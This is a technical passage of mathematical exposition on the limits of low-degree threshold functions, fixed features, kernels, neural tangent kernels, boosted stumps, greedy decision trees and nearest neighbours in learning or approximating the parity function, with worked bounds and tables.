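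A polynomial in the number of ones, m, achieves the bound when n − k is odd. With degree k, it can follow only k of parity's n changes of answer. The best place to spend them is around n/2, where most of the strings are. For n = 100 and k = 3, one can use

p(m) = (m − 48.5)(m − 49.5)(m − 50.5)

and answer "odd" when p is positive. This is right whenever the string has 48, 49, 50 or 51 ones. Above 51 the answer is always "odd" and below 48 it is always "even", so outside the middle block it is right on every other count. Since m is the sum of the 0/1 bits, multiplying out p gives products of at most three bits.

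| Degree k | Counts of ones it always gets right | Best accuracy | Average size of p on wrong strings, relative to right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49–50 | 54.0% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 48–51 | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 47–52 | 69.1% | 2.2 |
| 9 | 45–54 | 81.6% | 4.4 |
| 19 | 40–59 | 97.2% | 34 |

No rescaling gives any of the five polynomials an R² above zero. The last column follows from the balance between right and wrong outputs. At degree 19, p gets only 2.8% of the strings wrong, so its average size on those strings must be 34 times its average size on the rest. They are the strings with unusually many or few 1s, where a polynomial of degree 19 takes very large values.

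For long strings, the best accuracy is close to Φ(k/√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is because the number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, so a block of k + 1 counts around the middle extends about k/√n standard deviations to either side. Reaching 99% accuracy requires k to be about 2.3√n. For a million bits, that means interactions among roughly 2,300 of them, or about a quarter of one percent of the input. If k stays fixed while n grows, accuracy falls toward 50%. A linear threshold function beats 50% by about 0.4/√n, so its accuracy on strings of 10,000 bits is about 50.4%.

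These figures are compatible with the exact theorem because classifying the last few strings correctly takes a much higher degree. On 100 bits, degree 19 is enough to classify 97% of strings correctly, but degree 99 still errs on one string out of 2¹⁰⁰, and only degree 100 removes that error.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the bound tight, but as written it is tight only when n − k is odd. For n = 3 and k = 1, it gives a minimum error of 1/8, while the best linear threshold function errs on 2/8 of the strings. When n − k is even, the correct value is the bound for n − 1 bits at the same k. Fixing one bit leaves a degree-k threshold function of the other n − 1 bits, and the target becomes their parity or its negation, so the error on each half of the strings is at least the bound for n − 1 bits. A block placed exactly in the middle achieves this value. Three bits are therefore no harder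 than two for a linear threshold function, which reaches 75% accuracy on both. For 100 bits and k = 2, the same rule gives 58% accuracy, between the figures for degrees 1 and 3.

### When any output other than 0 or 1 is an error

With a threshold, a polynomial's outputs of 7 and 7,000 both count as "yes". Razborov and Viola (2012), in *Real Advantage*, studied a stricter rule, under which the polynomial is right on a string only if it outputs exactly the correct 0 or 1. Unlike squared error, this rule penalizes large and small mistakes equally.

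A low-degree polynomial can match parity on most short strings. With 0/1 bits, for example, x₁ + x₂ equals XOR on three of the four inputs. But Razborov and Viola proved that for long strings of n bits, no polynomial of degree up to ½ log₂ log₂ n matches parity on more than half of the inputs, the share that the constant 0 already matches. If the polynomial's output is thresholded, however, every increase in degree raises the best accuracy.

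Their proof depends on how many terms of the highest degree such a polynomial has with no bits in common. If there are at least √n, the polynomial's value is spread over so many numbers that it is 0 or 1 at most half the time. Otherwise, a fairly small set of bits touches every term of the highest degree, and fixing those bits lowers the degree. They repeat this step until either the first case applies or only a constant is left, with at least one bit still free. The parity of the free bits is odd half the time, so a constant of 0 or 1 is right on exactly half of the strings.

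The allowed degree grows slowly, reaching 2 at 65,536 bits and 3 at 2⁶⁴ bits. Meka, Nguyen and Vu later raised it to about log n/(15 log log n), and *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (Grebennikov, 2026) raised it to c log₂ n for any fixed c below ½, provided n is large enough. GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proof autonomously, and Grebennikov checked and rewrote it. The paper's central result is that if a polynomial of degree d has r terms of degree d, no two of which share a bit, the probability that it equals any given value is at most a constant times 2ᵈ√d/√r. When r is close to n, this bound is small as long as 2ᵈ is well below √n, which is why the proof needs c to be below ½.

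In the other direction, Razborov and Viola showed that degree of order √n is enough for 99% agreement. They use a polynomial in m that takes exactly the right values at a block of middle counts. For 100 bits, this gives at least 68% agreement at degree 9 and 95% at degree 19. The threshold figures are higher, 82% and 97%, because a threshold is also right at every second count outside the block. Nobody has closed the gap between log n and √n, so the lowest degree at which a polynomial beats a constant under this rule is unknown. Razborov and Viola had proposed parity as a candidate for a function that polynomials of degree log₂ n can barely approximate, and the new bound reaches only half that degree.

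### Sensitivity and the Gotsman–Linial conjecture

The bound of Aspnes and colleagues is specific to parity. A more general approach uses a function's total influence, also called its average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. Parity of n bits has total influence n, the maximum, because every flip changes the answer. The majority vote has the highest total influence of any linear threshold function, about 0.8√n, or 8 for 100 bits.

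This difference alone limits how well one can approximate the other. Suppose a function h disagrees with parity on a share ε of the strings. Choose a random string and flip one bit. Both strings are uniformly random, so the chance that h is wrong on at least one of them is at most 2ε. If h is right on both, its answer has changed. The total influence of h is therefore at least (1 − 2ε)n, which rearranges to

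accuracy ≤ ½ + (total influence of h) / 2n

For a linear threshold function on 100 bits, this gives ½ + 8/200 = 54%, which matches the first row of the table. The inequality holds with equality for every function in the table, because no two strings that the same function gets wrong differ in exactly one bit.

Gotsman and Linial conjectured in 1994 that the functions used above to approximate parity, which alternate on the d + 1 middle counts, have the largest total influence of any degree-d threshold function. Kane (2018), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, gives this conjectured maximum as of order d√n when n is much larger than d².

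The exact conjecture is false. Kim, Maldonado and Wellens (2017), in *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d=2*, used a computer search based on linear programming to find counterexamples of degree 2 for every odd n from 5 upwards. Brynmor Chapman independently found others. The best function in Kim and colleagues' family is not symmetric, which they called "shocking", since symmetric functions do attain the maximum at degree 1 and at degree n. It exceeds the conjectured maximum by a factor of only about 1 + 1/(8n), or roughly a tenth of a percent for 101 bits. The counterexamples don't affect the accuracy table, because the bound there has its own proof.

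Most applications need only the order of magnitude, so researchers turned to the weaker claim that total influence is at most a constant times d√n. Kane proved a bound with the right power of n for any fixed degree, but with extra factors of log n that grow quickly with d. Kim and colleagues point out that this bound exceeds n, and is therefore trivial, once d is around √(log n / log log n). The weaker claim was still open in early 2026 but is now a theorem. Grebennikov reports in an update dated 7 October 2026 that OpenAI had released a proof.

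Grebennikov's own paper proves a related bound that Kothari and colleagues had conjectured, for functions that test whether a polynomial is nonzero rather than positive. The proof represents multiplication by a function as a large matrix, with one row and one column for each product of bits. Multiplying by a low-degree polynomial changes the number of bits in a product only slightly, so most entries of its matrix are zero. This limits the rank of certain blocks, which in turn limits the total influence. According to Grebennikov, OpenAI's proof uses roughly similar ideas, plus several others.

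The theorem adds little for parity, but the flip argument works for any sensitive target. If flipping each bit changes the target's value with probability at least τ, a degree-d threshold function must err on at least τ/2 of the strings, minus a term of order d/√n. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2009. Their correction term shrinks much more slowly as n grows, but their result requires only a modest number of influential bits, some power of n. They fix a few bits at a time until, in most cases, no remaining bit has much influence on the threshold function, which then cannot match a target that still depends strongly on many bits.

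One of their examples is deciding whether the number of ones in a string is divisible by m. Always answering "no" is right about 1 − 1/m of the time, or about 67% for m = 3, and they showed that low-degree threshold functions do essentially no better on long strings. Parity is the case m = 2, so it is one of a family of counting problems that are all hard for these functions in this way.

According to Kim and colleagues, the O(d√n) bound implies that if each input bit flips independently with a small probability δ, a degree-d threshold function changes its answer with probability at most of order d√δ, regardless of n. At δ = 1%, a majority vote over many bits changes about 6% of the time, while the parity of 100 bits changes 43% of the time. The bound also makes it possible to learn degree-d threshold functions from uniformly random examples, to within error ε, in time n^O(d²/ε²), which is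 polynomial in n for fixed d and ε.

### Inputs that are not uniform

The pairing argument needs the two strings in each pair to be equally likely. If ones are rarer than zeros, they are not, and a linear model can pick up part of parity. Take two independent bits that are each 1 with probability ¼. The best linear fit to XOR is then ⅛ + ½(x₁ + x₂):

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | XOR | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
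| 0 | 0 | 9/16 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/16 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/16 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 1.125 |

The linear model's R² is 0.4, compared with 0 on uniform inputs. Thresholding its output at ½ gives 94% accuracy, though always answering 0 would give 62.5% on these inputs. The function is still XOR, with interaction order 2, but the row where the linear model fails has become rare.

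For n independent bits that are each 1 with probability p, let μ = 1 − 2p, the average of each bit in the ±1 encoding. Writing each xᵢ as μ + (xᵢ − μ) and multiplying out the product gives the best linear R²:

R² = nμ²ⁿ⁻²(1 − μ²) / (1 − μ²ⁿ)

This is zero for p = ½ and n ≥ 2, and positive for other values of p strictly between 0 and 1, though it can be tiny. With p = ¼ it falls from 0.4 for two bits to about 0.00003 for ten. With p = 1% it is 0.83 for ten bits and 0.07 for a hundred. The linear model does well when most strings contain at most a single one, because on those strings parity equals the number of ones. When strings often contain several ones, the advantage mostly disappears.

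The result fails if even one bit is biased. If x₁ is a fair coin and x₂ is 1 a quarter of the time, x₁ alone agrees with XOR on 75% of inputs and has an R² of ¼. So anyone who uses parity to show that a model has learned interactions needs to check how the test strings were generated and compare the model's score with a linear model's score on the same strings.

Changing the distribution of inputs can also make an easier function resemble parity. Harsha and Koroth (2011), in *Degree/Discrepancy Method*, lecture notes on communication complexity, prove that for every yes/no function and every d, either the function is a degree-d threshold function or some distribution of inputs gives it zero correlation with every function of d or fewer bits, but not both. By linear programming duality, a certain system of inequalities either has a solution, which gives the weights of the threshold function's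 polynomial, or has an obstruction, which gives the probabilities of the distribution.

The function "exactly one of three bits is on" has order 2. On uniform inputs, a linear model explains some of its variance, because the function is true half the time when x₁ = 0 and only a quarter of the time when x₁ = 1. But if the number of ones is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and their positions are chosen uniformly at random, each bit is on a third of the time whether the function is true or false. No single bit then carries any information about the answer, so a linear model has an R² of zero. Every function of order above d has a distribution on which sums of d-bit tests explain none of its variance. For parity on n bits, the uniform distribution has this property for every d below n.

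## Why features fixed in advance do not remove the limit

The Minsky–Papert theorem does not rule out a linear model that has the parity of all the bits as a feature, since the model can give that feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0. But choosing the right parity in advance requires knowing which bits matter. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own parity, and on uniform inputs a feature that matches one of these parities is uncorrelated with all the others. When the relevant subset is unknown, the same list of features has to work for every possible subset.

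A list of features is a fixed feature map if someone chooses it before seeing any data and then fits a linear model on top. Minsky and Papert limited how many bits each feature could read. Here a feature may read every bit and do any amount of computation, and the limit comes from the number of features.

### How much N features can explain

Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f times g over uniform inputs, and take any N features. Some set of at most N functions u₁, u₂, … has exactly the same weighted sums as the features, with the extra convenience that each uⱼ has a mean square of 1 and ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ = 0 for any two of them. The best least-squares fit to the parity χ_S of a subset S then explains this share of its variance:

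⟨u₁, χ_S⟩² + ⟨u₂, χ_S⟩² + …

For a fixed uⱼ, the numbers ⟨uⱼ, χ_S⟩ over all S are the coefficients of uⱼ in its expansion into products of ±1 bits. Their squares add up to the mean square of uⱼ, which is 1, so the total for N features is at most N. There are 2ⁿ parities, counting the constant as the parity of no bits, so the average per parity is at most N/2ⁿ. If only the parities of k bits are candidates, the total is still at most N, and the average is at most N/C(n, k).

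A lookup table, in which each feature detects a single string, reaches the first of these bounds. A model with N such features can store the right answers for N strings and output 0 on the others, which gives it an R² of N/2ⁿ on every parity. So no set of N fixed features does better on the average parity than memorizing N strings.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short account of this argument, which goes back at least to a 1993 lemma by Andrew Barron. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every parity, a model needs at least (1 − ε)2ⁿ features, or (1 − ε)C(n, k) if the parities have k bits. Hsu's theorem also covers random features and targets that are only nearly uncorrelated, though the bound weakens as the correlations between targets grow. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*,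 had proved essentially the same bound for parities. Both results hold however large the weights are.

### Thirty bits and a hundred bits

How much this matters in practice depends on n and k. For three relevant bits out of 30, there are only 4,060 candidate products, so we can use them all as features. Ordinary least squares then needs about as many examples as features, or a few thousand, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, which favors solutions with few nonzero weights, can reduce the number of examples much further. Kamath and colleagues point out that a linear model with this penalty can learn any finite class of functions if every function in the class is a feature, but they consider this little different from searching the class directly.

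If the parity depends on ten of 100 input bits, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten. Storing a four-byte weight for each set would take about 69 terabytes.

| Bits (n) | Relevant bits (k) | Candidate parities | Highest average R² with a million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 100% |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 1.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.000006% |
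| 100 | unknown | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 10⁻²² % |

Each noise-free label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 44 labels contain enough information to pick out one 10-bit parity among 1.7 × 10¹³. Solving equations modulo 2 finds it from slightly more than 100 examples, so the limit does not come from a lack of data.

### Exact classification and margins

A low R² does not rule out high accuracy, as the thresholds on 100 bits showed, so classification needs its own bounds. Jürgen Forster proved the first one for parity in 2001. The parities form a table with one row per subset, one column per n-bit string and entries of ±1. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can match the sign of every entry. In their lecture notes *Razborov Disjointness Lower Bound, Forster's Theorem*, Hardt and Vijayaraghavan summarize the method as showing that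 the table has a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Because the rows of the parity table are uncorrelated, its spectral norm is 2^(n/2), the smallest possible for a ±1 table of that size.

Suppose N features give every string x a vector φ(x), and every subset S has a weight vector w_S for which w_S·φ(x) always has the sign of χ_S(x). Scaling all the vectors to length 1 changes no signs. The proof then compares two facts about the average size of w_S·φ(x):

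- Forster showed that a change of coordinates can spread the vectors φ(x) evenly over all N directions without changing any sign. The average of (w_S·φ(x))² is then exactly 1/N. Since w_S·φ(x) is never larger than 1 in absolute value, its average absolute value is at least 1/N.
- The small spectral norm forces the average of χ_S(x)·(w_S·φ(x)) over the whole table to be at most 2^(−n/2), for any vectors of length 1. If every sign is right, this is the same as the average absolute value.

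So 1/N ≤ 2^(−n/2), and N is at least 2^(n/2). For 100 bits that is about 10¹⁵ features. If only the k-bit parities have to be right, the same calculation gives a minimum of √C(n, k) features, or about 4.2 million for ten bits out of 100. These numbers are smaller than the ones for squared error, but the bound holds however large the weights are and however close the correct answers are to the threshold.

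The second fact limits the margin, and it holds even with infinitely many features. The margin is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest feature vector, when all feature vectors have length at most 1. For some parity, the margin is at most 2^(−n/2), or 1/√C(n, k) in the k-bit case. Using the products themselves as features, with each feature vector scaled to length 1, achieves exactly this margin.

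Margins matter because they guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes a perceptron makes while learning. Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, use Novikoff's 1962 theorem that this limit is 1/γ² if the margin is γ and the separating plane passes through the origin. For ten bits out of 100, the best such guarantee is therefore 1.7 × 10¹³ mistakes, the same as the number of candidates.

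Ben-David and colleagues showed that such failures are common. They considered classes of m yes/no functions on m inputs with a fixed VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. By counting, they showed that there are far more such classes than a small number of features could represent. As the VC dimension grows, most classes need close to m features, and their margins are hardly better than the 1/√m that a lookup table achieves. This remains true if the model may err on a small share of the inputs that shrinks as m grows.

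The counting argument shows that most classes are hard to embed, but it doesn't identify any of them, so it doesn't show that parity is hard. Ben-David and colleagues asked "who cares about the vast majority?" if the important classes embed well. Some important classes do, such as ANDs of any selection of n variables and their negations, which need only n features and have a margin of order 1/n. Parity is the natural counterexample, a simple and useful class that embeds about as badly as possible.

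### Bounds that tolerate errors

Forster's bound asks for a perfect classifier. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, allow errors but limit the weights. Their Theorem 1 takes N features with values between −1 and 1 and a weight vector of length at most B, and it measures failure by the hinge loss, max(1 − yŷ, 0), where y is the correct label and ŷ the model's output. A model that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1. The number of relevant bits k is odd, at least 3 and at most n/16. Half of the inputs are uniform, and in the other half the relevant bits are all equal. For at least one choice of the k bits, every such model then has a loss of at least

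½ − √N·B / (2ᵏ√2)

Daniely and Malach include the equal bits for their other theorem, which proves that gradient descent can train a network on the same inputs. The lower bound counts the loss on these bits as zero, so it starts from ½. On the uniform half alone, the bound is 1 − √(2N)·B/2ᵏ. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) restates the theorem in a more convenient form, in which the loss is at least 1/3 if N and B are polynomial in n.

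The proof examines the gradient of the loss at zero weights, which consists of the correlations between the features and the parity. Since each feature has only a total of 1 to divide among all the squared correlations, the gradient is tiny for the average parity, and convexity then prevents the loss from falling far. A shorter calculation gives a stronger bound on uniform inputs. The hinge loss is never less than 1 − yŷ, and the average of yŷ is at most B times the length of the same vector of correlations. Averaged over the k-bit parities, the loss is therefore at least

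1 − B·√(N / C(n, k))

with no condition on k. For 11 bits out of 176, Daniely and Malach's bound becomes empty once N·B² reaches about 2 million, and this one holds out until about 9 × 10¹⁶.

Neither version limits accuracy directly. A model with small outputs can have the right sign almost everywhere and still have a hinge loss near 1. The known bounds on accuracy alone are very weak when the weights are unrestricted. Kamath and colleagues prove that a model needs on the order of n features to predict each single bit with any fixed error rate below 50%. Single bits are parities too, so the bound also applies to the class of all parities, but it is far from exponential.

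They also explain why a better bound is hard to prove. A depth-2 threshold circuit takes a threshold of other thresholds. If such a circuit with polynomially many gates could read both a subset S and a string x and output χ_S(x), then polynomially many random features would be enough to classify every parity accurately. Proving that this requires more than polynomially many features would therefore also prove that no such circuit exists, and nobody knows how to rule out polynomial-size circuits of this kind for any explicit function. Recent lower bounds are stronger but still polynomial. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved a bound above n² gates, after a decade in which the record stood just below n². Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR*, proved a bound of nearly n³ connections.

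| Source of the bound | Requirement for every parity of n bits | Limit on weights | Features needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | mean squared error of at most ε | none | (1 − ε)2ⁿ |
| Forster | correct sign on every string | none | 2^(n/2) |
| Daniely and Malach, with k = n/16 | hinge loss well below 1 on uniform inputs | length at most B | order of 2^(n/8)/B² |
| Kamath and colleagues | fixed error rate below 50% | none | order of n |

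### Kernels exchange features for examples

Kernel methods seem to get around the large number of features because the computer never has to write them down. Instead, it uses a function K(x, z) that measures how similar two strings are and equals the inner product of their feature vectors. For the k-bit products, K depends only on the number of positions where x and z differ, and it is quick to calculate even when there are 1.7 × 10¹³ products.

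The saving in memory comes at a cost in examples. After seeing T strings x₁, …, x_T with their labels, a kernel method predicts with a function of the form

α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + α_T K(x, x_T)

in which only the α's depend on the labels. The T functions K(x, xᵢ) are therefore T fixed features, and the earlier bound applies with T in place of N. Hsu concludes that every kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)C(n, k) examples to guarantee an error of ε on all k-bit parities. Kamath and colleagues note that the same form of predictor results from every rule that trades fit against the length of the weight vector, so changing the type of regularization does not help.

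Choosing the strings by hand does not help a kernel method either, provided the choice comes before the labels. The labels of the 100 strings that contain a single 1 are enough to identify the relevant subset, because each label shows whether that bit belongs to it. Yet a kernel method with the same 100 labels explains, on average, less than one part in 10¹¹ of the variance of a 10-bit parity. Hsu credits Sébastien Bubeck with pointing out this contrast. It persists when some of the labels are wrong, because efficient algorithms for hand-picked strings can tolerate such noise.

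Most standard kernels also treat all bit positions alike. If the training strings are uniformly random, such a kernel does equally well, in expectation, on every k-bit parity, so the bound on the average also holds for each parity. Knowing which bits are relevant therefore helps only if one changes the kernel. For fixed k, C(n, k) grows like nᵏ. This agrees with *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026), in which kernel regression needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn a k-bit parity, while a network can compute that parity with a number of neurons proportional to k.

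### Gaussian kernels and the parity of all the bits

When k = n there is only one candidate, and the symmetry argument gives no bound. A popular kernel, the Gaussian, nevertheless does very badly on it. For strings of bits it equals γ^D, where D is the number of positions in which the two strings differ and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the kernel's width. Each position contributes a factor of

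(1 + γ)/2 + (1 − γ)/2 · xᵢzᵢ

which is 1 if the bits agree and γ if they differ. Multiplying out the factors shows that a Gaussian kernel machine is a linear model on all 2ⁿ products of bits, each scaled down according to its size. With γ = ½, every extra bit in a product divides its contribution to the kernel by 3. For 20 bits, the full parity's contribution is 2⁻⁴⁰, so representing it takes a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Regularization penalizes large weights, and so works against parity more than against any other product.

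Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux showed in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that a machine needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ Gaussians to get the parity of n bits right on every string, or 524,288 for 20 bits. The bound holds when the Gaussians all have the same width and their centers are strings of bits, as they are when the centers are training examples.

The proof first leaves out the constant term and shows, by induction on n, that every string must then have a Gaussian with a coefficient whose sign matches the string's parity. Take two strings that differ only in the last bit, with coefficients a and b. On inputs with the same last bit as the first string, the second string's Gaussian equals γ times the first's, so the pair acts as one Gaussian with coefficient a + γb. On the other inputs, the pair acts as one Gaussian with coefficient b + γa. By the induction hypothesis,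 these two coefficients must have opposite signs, say a + γb > 0 and b + γa < 0, which requires a to be positive and b negative.

A constant term has the same effect on the strings as adding the same amount β to all 2ⁿ coefficients. Strings without a Gaussian then all have the coefficient β. The sign of a string's coefficient must match its parity, so these strings all have the same parity. At least half of the strings, 2ⁿ⁻¹, therefore need a Gaussian. This bound is exact, because a Gaussian on every even string and a suitable negative constant are enough to compute parity.

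Bengio and colleagues point out that n + 1 Gaussians suffice if their centers can lie anywhere. One way is to place them on the cube's diagonal, where all coordinates are equal. With bits written as 0 and 1, the value of such a Gaussian on a string with m ones is a constant times rᵐ, where r depends on the center. A weighted sum of n + 1 such powers can match any function of the number of ones, including parity, so for n = 20, 21 Gaussians can replace 524,288. But choosing these centers requires knowing that the target depends only on the number of ones.

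This theorem concerns one known target, unlike the averages over many parities. It covers only exact agreement and one kind of kernel. Bengio and colleagues took it as evidence about a wider class of methods, which assume that nearby inputs have similar outputs, an assumption parity violates at every string.

### Networks that stay near their starting weights

Random features are also fixed features. If a network's hidden layer has random weights and only its output layer is trained, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron, the network is a linear model on its hidden units, so the bounds apply to it.

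They also apply to some networks in which every weight changes. If training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight at the start. This is a linear model with one feature per weight, plus the initial output, and its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. As *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out, the architecture alone determines the features of this kernel, so they do not depend on the data. A network with a billion weights in this regime would explain, on average, at most 0.006% of the variance in a 10-bit parity of 100 bits.

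Making the network wider adds features but does not reduce the number of examples required. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) concludes that networks in this regime cannot learn parities from few examples, however large they are or however long they train. A similar limit applies to inputs that are not bits. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that when the inputs are points on a sphere in n dimensions, kernels of this type need close to nᵏ examples, for fixed k, to learn certain degree-k polynomials of one unknown direction.

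These results show the limits of an approximation that theorists use because it is easy to analyze. They do not settle what ordinary networks can learn, because the weights of those networks often move far from their starting values.

### Features that depend on the data

All of these bounds require features that do not depend on the labels. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, extend Daniely and Malach's theorem to inputs built from hidden patterns, where the number of relevant patterns present determines the label. They prove that no fixed feature map of polynomial size, with weights of polynomial length, works for every such problem. Each problem has a small feature map that gives zero loss, but the map differs from problem to problem. A network that adjusts its hidden units can move towards the right one.

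A kernel can also adapt. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), as its title indicates, changes the kernel's weights between rounds of fitting, so a bound for one fixed kernel does not cover the whole procedure.

Algorithms that adapt their features to the data can also fail to learn parity. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) studied statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. They proved that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a class of functions if and only if some kernel class can approximate every function in it slightly better than a constant can. No kernel class does this for the class of all parities on uniform inputs, so no efficient statistical-query algorithm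 can learn that class, whatever features it builds. Solving equations modulo 2 avoids this limit because it uses the individual examples.

These averaging bounds do not apply to a single parity known beforehand. One feature is enough to represent it, and an average over 2ⁿ parities does not constrain any particular one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* points out that statistical-query bounds have the same gap. They show that every algorithm has some parity it cannot learn, but they do not explain why networks have trouble with the parity of all the bits, which is the one usually tried.

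## Parity as a test of additive models, trees, boosting and nearest neighbours

A typical parity test trains one learner on one target and reports its accuracy. Interpreting that accuracy requires knowing what that kind of learner would score and why. The running example is the parity of three bits among ten. With bits coded as ±1, the target is x₁x₂x₃, and x₄ to x₁₀ have no effect. A random 200 of the 1,024 possible strings, correctly labelled, form the training set, and the other 824 form the test set.

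There are only 120 ways to choose three bits out of ten, so 200 labels contain far more information than a learner needs to identify the right three. If a learner fails on this task, a lack of data can't be the reason.

### Adding up single inputs and pairs

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Naive Bayes does the same, but gets the weights by estimating how often each bit is on in each class and treating the bits as independent. In the example, each bit is on half the time in both classes, so with enough data both methods predict a probability of ½ for every string. Additive models replace each weighted input with a curve, but a bit has only two values and a straight line passes through any two points, so additive models of bits are linear.

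Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each one to the errors of those before it. The smallest trees, called stumps, have a single split. Every stump predicts parity correctly on exactly half of all strings, so boosting has no useful first step. Better training would not help, because a sum of stumps is still an additive model. *The Success of AdaBoost and Its Application in Portfolio Management* (2021) proves that stumps cannot handle the parity of k features even when the labels have no noise. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that trees need a depth of at least about n to capture an interaction among n features.

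Whether a sum of trees can fit parity depends on how many features each tree tests along a single branch. A tree of depth 2 can split on x₁ at the top, x₂ on the left and x₃ on the right, and so use all three relevant bits. But each leaf depends on only two of them, and no sum of such trees explains any of the variance in x₁x₂x₃. Similarly, a linear model with all 45 pairwise products solves XOR exactly but has an R² of 0 on three-bit parity. Adding the 120 triple products brings the number of weights to 176, which is still fewer than the 200 training examples, so least squares will normally recover the target exactly.

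The best linear threshold function would score 75% on the example. Logistic regression doesn't find it because, as with XOR, its average loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

### Greedy trees

A decision tree checks one bit at a time and gives an answer at each leaf. For the tree to always be right, the path to each leaf must check every relevant bit, since flipping an unchecked one would change the correct answer but not the tree's. Parity of k bits therefore needs 2ᵏ leaves. The example needs eight, and a tree of depth 3 is enough.

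The standard training method, CART (classification and regression trees), is greedy. It chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the labels within the two halves, then does the same inside each half. On the parity of three bits, neither the first split nor the second reduces the variance, whichever bits they use. If both were on relevant bits, the third split removes all of the variance.

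If CART breaks ties at random, the first split on a string's path uses a relevant bit with probability 3/10, and the second uses another with probability 2/9. CART then chooses the third relevant bit, because it now determines the label. On average, only one string in 15 reaches a correct leaf this way and the rest are classified at chance, so a tree of depth 3 averages about 53% accuracy. An exhaustive search over trees of the same depth finds the exact rule.

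Changing the gain formula doesn't help. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) points out that all existing top-down methods score a split by the mix of labels on each side, and uses the parity of two unknown attributes to show why no such method can have a universal guarantee. Irrelevant features can even score higher than relevant ones. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives conditions under which a greedy tree on XOR data must choose a noise feature at the root, while looking two splits ahead recovers the interaction. With continuous inputs, the position of the cut is arbitrary too. In *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023), points in a square are labelled by the XOR of which half each coordinate falls in. CART places its first cut at random and the next ones correctly at ½, so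 a tree of depth 2 is exact only if the first cut happens to fall at ½.

If the stopping rule requires a minimum gain from every split, the tree stops at the root and outputs a constant. A method that grows the tree before pruning it can keep all three levels, because together they remove every error.

Deeper trees can succeed by luck. After five random splits on ten bits, half of all paths include at least two of the three relevant bits, and about six of the 200 training strings remain on each path. If a path includes only two of the relevant bits, splitting on the third separates its remaining strings perfectly. A tree grown until every leaf is pure should therefore score well above 50% on unseen strings.

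This luck becomes rarer as irrelevant bits are added. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that the number of examples a greedy tree needs for parity grows exponentially with the total number of bits, d. Their proof compares the tree with one trained after deleting a relevant bit from the data. The remaining bits are independent of the label, so the second tree's splits are random, and the two trees differ only on paths where these random splits reach a relevant bit. For three relevant bits among 1,000 and a million noise-free examples, the theorem implies that a greedy tree leaves at least 95% of the variance unexplained on average, and a random forest, which averages many randomized trees, at least 91%. By contrast, a tree that minimizes the training error over all trees of depth 3 needs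 a number of examples proportional only to log d. For ten bits, the theorem gives no bound for samples of more than five strings, so it doesn't apply to the running example.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training string. For the parity of all n bits, the n strings that differ from a given string in one bit all have the opposite label. So if the training set contains every string except the one being classified, the classifier is always wrong.

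With three relevant bits out of ten, seven of a string's ten closest neighbours have the same label and three have the opposite one, so a majority vote among all ten would always be right. With only 200 training strings, the nearest training string to an unseen string is at distance 1 about 89% of the time, and copying its label is right with probability 0.7. At distance 2 the probability drops to 24/45. Overall accuracy is about 68%. The R² of the same ±1 predictions is about −0.28, worse than predicting a constant, because each wrong prediction misses by 2.

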